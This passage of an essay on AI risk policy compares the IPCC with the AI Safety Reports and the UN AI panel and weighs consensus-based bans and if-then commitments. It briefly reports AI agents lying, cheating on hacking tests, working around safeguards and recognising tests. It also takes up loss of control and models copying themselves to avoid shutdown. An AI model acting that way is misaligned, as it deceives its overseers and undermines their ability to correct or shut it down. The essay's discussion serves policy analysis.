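Critics told the news agency that the companies wanted to shape the rules and attract investors before listing their shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers such as military AI. A pause in training is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, since it costs money. Anthropic called for a slower pace while its own progress was about twice as fast as before. One would expect this if each company is afraid to slow down alone, but also if the company wanted credit for caution without slowing down.

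Other people changed their position on safety without coming to expect extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the companies weren't nearly careful enough. thezvi describes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as not especially worried about existential risk.

The incidents give LeCun little reason to change his mind, because a model that cheats on a hacking test doesn't contradict his view that defenders will have AI too. A widespread attack that well-equipped defenders repeatedly failed to stop would be much stronger evidence against that view.

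### Whether science can keep up

Cotra compares science to a court. A court ignores rumours about a defendant even when they are good evidence, and science also has strict rules about which arguments count. These rules make both slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

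She thinks the slowness is usually worthwhile. Scientists try to collect evidence so strong that people will accept it whatever their priors, and rules such as peer review protect the result from everyone's biases. She is therefore more sympathetic than most people concerned about AI risk to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on extinction probabilities. If governments relaxed their scientific standards, she would expect bans on vaccines sooner than well-designed AI safety rules.

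But she also thinks these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because the field changes faster than researchers can study it, as it did with the developer trials. Her hope rests on the unusual amount of evidence. Researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying and working around safeguards, and every new model provides more. She doesn't expect the evidence ever to match that linking smoking to lung cancer, but she thinks a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards could still form in time.

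The study of AISI's incident partly supports her. Within three months, a government body and the company that made the model had analysed the same events, shared their findings and published separate reports. They agreed on most of the facts and set out where their explanations differed. Disputes about drugs or chemicals have often taken years to reach that stage.

Her argument is weaker where the evidence is private. AISI's researchers needed the models' full written reasoning, and METR needed Anthropic's internal data, so other scientists can't simply repeat the work. Thousands more examples of today's agents cheating would also help little, because they would make researchers surer only about today's agents, which are no longer the main thing they disagree about. When the two reports on Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic had already built its successor.

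## Official assessments and decisions taken before experts agree

Ministers can't read every incident report and preprint, so to learn what scientists think, they usually ask a panel to read the research and agree on a summary. The best-known such panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UK government drew on the IPCC's practice when it set up the first international assessment of AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also concluded from the experience of climate change that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards acting together.

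### How the climate panel reaches agreement

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Its authors do no new research for it and only assess what others have published. They produce each report in three stages:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses among them. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the bureau chose 234 authors from 66 countries.
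2. Outside experts review the first draft, then experts and governments review the second. The 2021 report drew more than 78,000 comments. Review editors check that the authors have taken them seriously.
3. The authors write a summary for policymakers, and government delegates go through it line by line until nobody objects. The authors are in the room and can refuse changes that contradict the full report.

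The assessment uses fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. It also rates confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

Experts can agree on a term and still disagree widely about the probability. On the same scale, "unlikely" covers 0% to 33%. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, the quartiles for the risk of extinction or a similar disaster were 1% and 25%, so researchers who gave either number could sign a sentence calling the risk unlikely.

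People on both sides of the climate debate have accused the IPCC of hiding dissent. The atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen, a lead author of the 2001 report, complained that its summary played down the uncertainties. A US National Academy of Sciences committee that included Lindzen looked into this the same year. It agreed that the summary emphasized uncertainty less than the chapters did, but found the two consistent. It also noted that delegates had changed nothing without the consent of the chapters' leading authors.

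Other critics think that a text everyone has to accept will be too cautious. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In 2007, for instance, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because it thought the research was too thin to put a number on it. The summary mentioned the omission, but the numbers were easier to remember. In 2021 the IPCC said that, with very high emissions, it couldn't rule out a rise of nearly two metres.

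Caution protects a panel's reputation, though. The 2007 assessment also contained a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The IPCC had to admit the mistake in 2010, and people who already distrusted the panel used it against them. One exaggeration may well damage trust in a panel more than several underestimates. But if a panel on AI left out extreme outcomes for lack of agreement, it would omit the main subject of the dispute.

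Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call line-by-line approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The usual reply is that governments can't easily disown findings they have approved word by word, and that they can't edit the chapters this way.

### From 1896 to 1990

The IPCC was created long after scientists began studying how carbon dioxide warms the planet. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. In 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar argued that the warming had already begun, but few scientists believed him. Charles Keeling started measuring carbon dioxide in the air on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958. In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of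 warming. The IPCC gave the same range in its first report in 1990, 94 years after Arrhenius's calculation.

The IPCC's first report said that emissions were certain to strengthen the greenhouse effect, but that scientists were unlikely to detect the change unequivocally for at least another decade. Governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992 anyway, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The IPCC first reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995, and called human influence unequivocal only in 2021.

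The treaty set no binding limits, and the world's fossil fuel emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Governments took their first decision before scientists agreed that people had changed the climate, and the later agreement didn't lead them to cut emissions by much. Even if experts reach a consensus on AI risk, policy will probably be delayed in a similar way.

### Two panels on AI

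Scientists have assessed AI much faster. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first edition. Each country at the summit nominated one person to an advisory panel, as did the United Nations. If the advisers couldn't agree on the content, the chair decided, so a government's nominee couldn't block a sentence. Advisers who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

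Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, who proved the theorem on why people may never agree about evidence. Few documents on AI risk have had help from people whose views differ so much. But under the report's disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views, so the involvement of Narayanan and Hinton doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The published list of advisers' countries includes 29 countries but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

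The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. The UN selected its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). They serve three-year terms, independently of governments and companies (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). Bengio chairs this panel too, with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The panel does not cover military AI.

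The UN General Assembly asked its scientific panel on AI to document disagreements as well as consensus. In the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), the members call their text a "broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures the disagreements one would expect among 40 experts. They want the panel to publish what share of members counts as a consensus and how it treats minority views. One of these critics, Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. The panel has time to respond before its first comprehensive report, which is planned for 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

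### What the panels have agreed about losing control

"Loss of control" means AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme cases "highly contentious". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that opinion still varied greatly, but it reported a "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats that finding.

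| Edition | What the writers treat as agreed | What they treat as disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Report, May 2024 | Little research assesses the risk | Whether capable enough agents will arrive in the medium term, and whether safeguards will be ready |
| AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | Whether loss of control within several years is implausible, likely, or unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention |
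| AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Current systems still lack them, but are improving and more often recognise tests | How likely it is, because experts disagree about future capabilities, behaviour and use |
| UN panel, July 2026 | Nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, or a scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions | They set out no dispute over how likely it is |

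In the AI Safety Reports, experts agree mainly about present systems and disagree about future ones. Agreement about present systems goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, systems a year later could complete tasks three to eight times as long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups report every six months, with extra reports on urgent topics. Even in six months, the tasks could become about two or three times as long.

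In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough for a loss of control to occur. This agreed finding was probably still true that summer, though by a smaller margin, judging by the hacking incidents and METR's review of the July models.

The UN panel's members give examples of questions on which they can't yet draw confident conclusions. These include jobs, productivity, energy use and help for terrorists who want biological weapons, but not loss of control. It is more likely that the panels behind the two 2026 reports chose different things to write about than that experts stopped disagreeing about loss of control in the five months between them.

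The two panels aren't independent either. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 AI Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report for several of its claims. Where the two panels agree, the UN panel's agreement therefore adds less support than an independent group's would.

Neither panel recommends policies. Both describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early could entrench useless rules and waiting for proof could lead to serious harm. When the UN report came out, however, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

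### A ban until scientists agree

Some people want the rules to require expert agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

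The Statement sets two conditions but doesn't name anyone to certify the consensus. The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific agreement, but it hasn't published a threshold for what counts as agreement. Bengio, who chairs the AI Safety Report, can settle disputes over its wording, but he signed the Statement. A poll would avoid giving one person the decision, but somebody would have to choose whom to ask.

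The share of members who must agree matters a great deal. Suppose a planned system is safe, and each of the UN panel's 40 members has an independent 5% chance of judging otherwise. A 95% threshold for consensus allows only two members to dissent, so the panel would wrongly withhold its approval about a third of the time. A 90% threshold allows four, which reduces that to about 5% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because members who talk to each other don't judge independently.

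Scientists would also have to agree on what "safely" means. If it meant at most a 1% risk of extinction or a similar outcome, only about a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey would have agreed that future AI met the standard. But that survey asked about AI in general, so the researchers might be more confident about a particular design if there were good evidence that it was safe.

Any rule that depends on consensus favours the people who like what happens in the meantime. Under the Statement, people who never want superintelligence would gain from prolonging the dispute, and so would companies that had fallen behind in the race to build it. With a 95% threshold, three members who refused to agree could block consensus on a panel of 40. Under the opposite rule, with no strict regulation until scientists agree that the danger is real, AI companies would gain from the dispute, as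 tobacco companies did. Two months of organised debate closed only a fifth of the gap between concerned and sceptical people, so either rule could stay in force for a very long time.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the consensus clause in particular. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi quotes Ball as saying he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but couldn't see how existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed, was surprised because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Ball also worried about the power a global body would need to enforce such a ban.

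The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. That seems right, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, whereas a regulator would have to predict which training run would produce a superintelligence. Zvi, who also signed, doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. He adds that the Statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a ban would hardly affect them for now.

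One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. Probably very few have. The biologists who paused their work before Asilomar resumed it under safety rules, without first agreeing that it was safe.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in 2026 would ban superintelligence and halt "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. The regulator could finish those rules while scientists still disagreed, so the halt could end without anyone having to certify a consensus. This would be procedural closure in Beauchamp's sense. Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, supported the plan, as did 63% of Republicans.

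### Who has to prove what

These proposals stem from a dispute about the burden of proof. Supporters of strong precaution think developers should show their product is safe before they build or sell it, as drug companies already have to do. The UN panel's members point out that AI has no rigorous, standardised independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share.

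The case for precaution depends on the cost of each mistake. Allowing a system is the better choice if:

odds of disaster < cost of wrongly forbidding it ÷ cost of wrongly allowing it

If wrongly allowing a system would be 100 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, the odds of catastrophe have to be below 1 to 100 to justify allowing it. The median sceptic in the debate experiment, who put the risk at 0.12%, would then allow the system, and the median concerned participant, who put it at 20%, would forbid it. If wrongly allowing it would be 1,000 times as bad, even that sceptic would just about forbid it. People who count the loss of all future generations would put the ratio far higher, while those who expect AI to cure major diseases soon would put it lower.

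The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution, taken literally, forbids everything, because delay can also kill people, for instance by holding up a medicine. Supporters can answer that a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible, but any deaths the delay causes are also permanent. The formula allows for both mistakes, but using it requires someone to estimate the probability.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reposted on their site in 2026, argues that a government has to be able to justify its use of power to the people it restricts. They write that a core principle of liberal democracy is that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, the dispute over extinction probabilities shows that those estimates are such beliefs. They don't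 object to forecasts as academic work or as a guide for companies' own decisions.

Their example is a restriction on releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The restriction would certainly burden people who use such models, to guard against a danger that the government couldn't demonstrate to them. They think a policy most needs explaining when it imposes a large burden and some groups bear much more of it than others.

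The argument has a gap, because developers also impose risks on other people. If a company builds a system that might kill everyone, the public bears that risk without agreeing to it, and reasonable people can reject the company's belief that the system is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a risk needs some evidence before it counts, since otherwise a government would have to plan for alien invasions, an example they mention. That is a good reply to an unsupported guess of 10%, but a much weaker one to the incidents of 2026, which an official can describe to the public without giving a probability.

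Those incidents would easily justify a rule that companies isolate their hacking tests from the internet, and would partly justify compulsory outside testing. A worldwide ban on superintelligence needs a much stronger justification, because people would give up far more and the case for it depends on claims about systems that don't exist. Governments sometimes make expensive decisions based on contested forecasts, such as buying weapons for a war that may never come. Voters can at least remove a government whose forecasts they reject, provided they survive its mistake.

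### Policies that both camps can accept

Several measures, such as having companies report serious incidents, don't require anyone to accept a probability of extinction. The UN panel's members note that providers of high-risk systems in the European Union will have to report them, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already run incident databases. Reporting would give concerned people earlier warning and sceptics a record that could show how rarely anything goes badly wrong.

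Outside testing with proper access would also produce evidence that both sides could use, and it helps against present harms such as biased systems. Governments can protect power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks whether they expect the attacker to be a criminal or an AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe such measures as building resilience, which is needed because safeguards on AI systems will sometimes fail. In their 2026 preface, Narayanan and Kapoor say they want a "big tent" safety movement instead of one centred on superintelligence, and these measures would fit in it.

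People who disagree about whether a particular danger will appear can still support an "if-then" commitment, which sets out in advance what will happen if it does. Suppose companies would have to spend $10 billion on extra safeguards if testers found that models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, the debate experiment's best crux. The median concerned participant, who gave this a 25% chance, would expect the commitment to cost $2.5 billion and would consider that well worth spending. The median sceptic, who gave it a 1% chance, would expect it to cost $100 million and would consider that a small price for insurance against being wrong.

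Without rules agreed beforehand, a government may act suddenly. Tucker and colleagues describe a June 2026 directive from the US Department of Commerce that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Officials lifted the suspension after 18 days. No process set out in law governed either decision, so officials acted at their own discretion, and neither the company nor the public could know in advance what would trigger or end the suspension.

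Someone still has to decide when the condition in an if-then rule has been met. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but Anthropic had written that threshold and controlled much of the evidence. Companies and governments would do better to choose the tester, and settle what data the tester can see, while both camps still think the result might support them.
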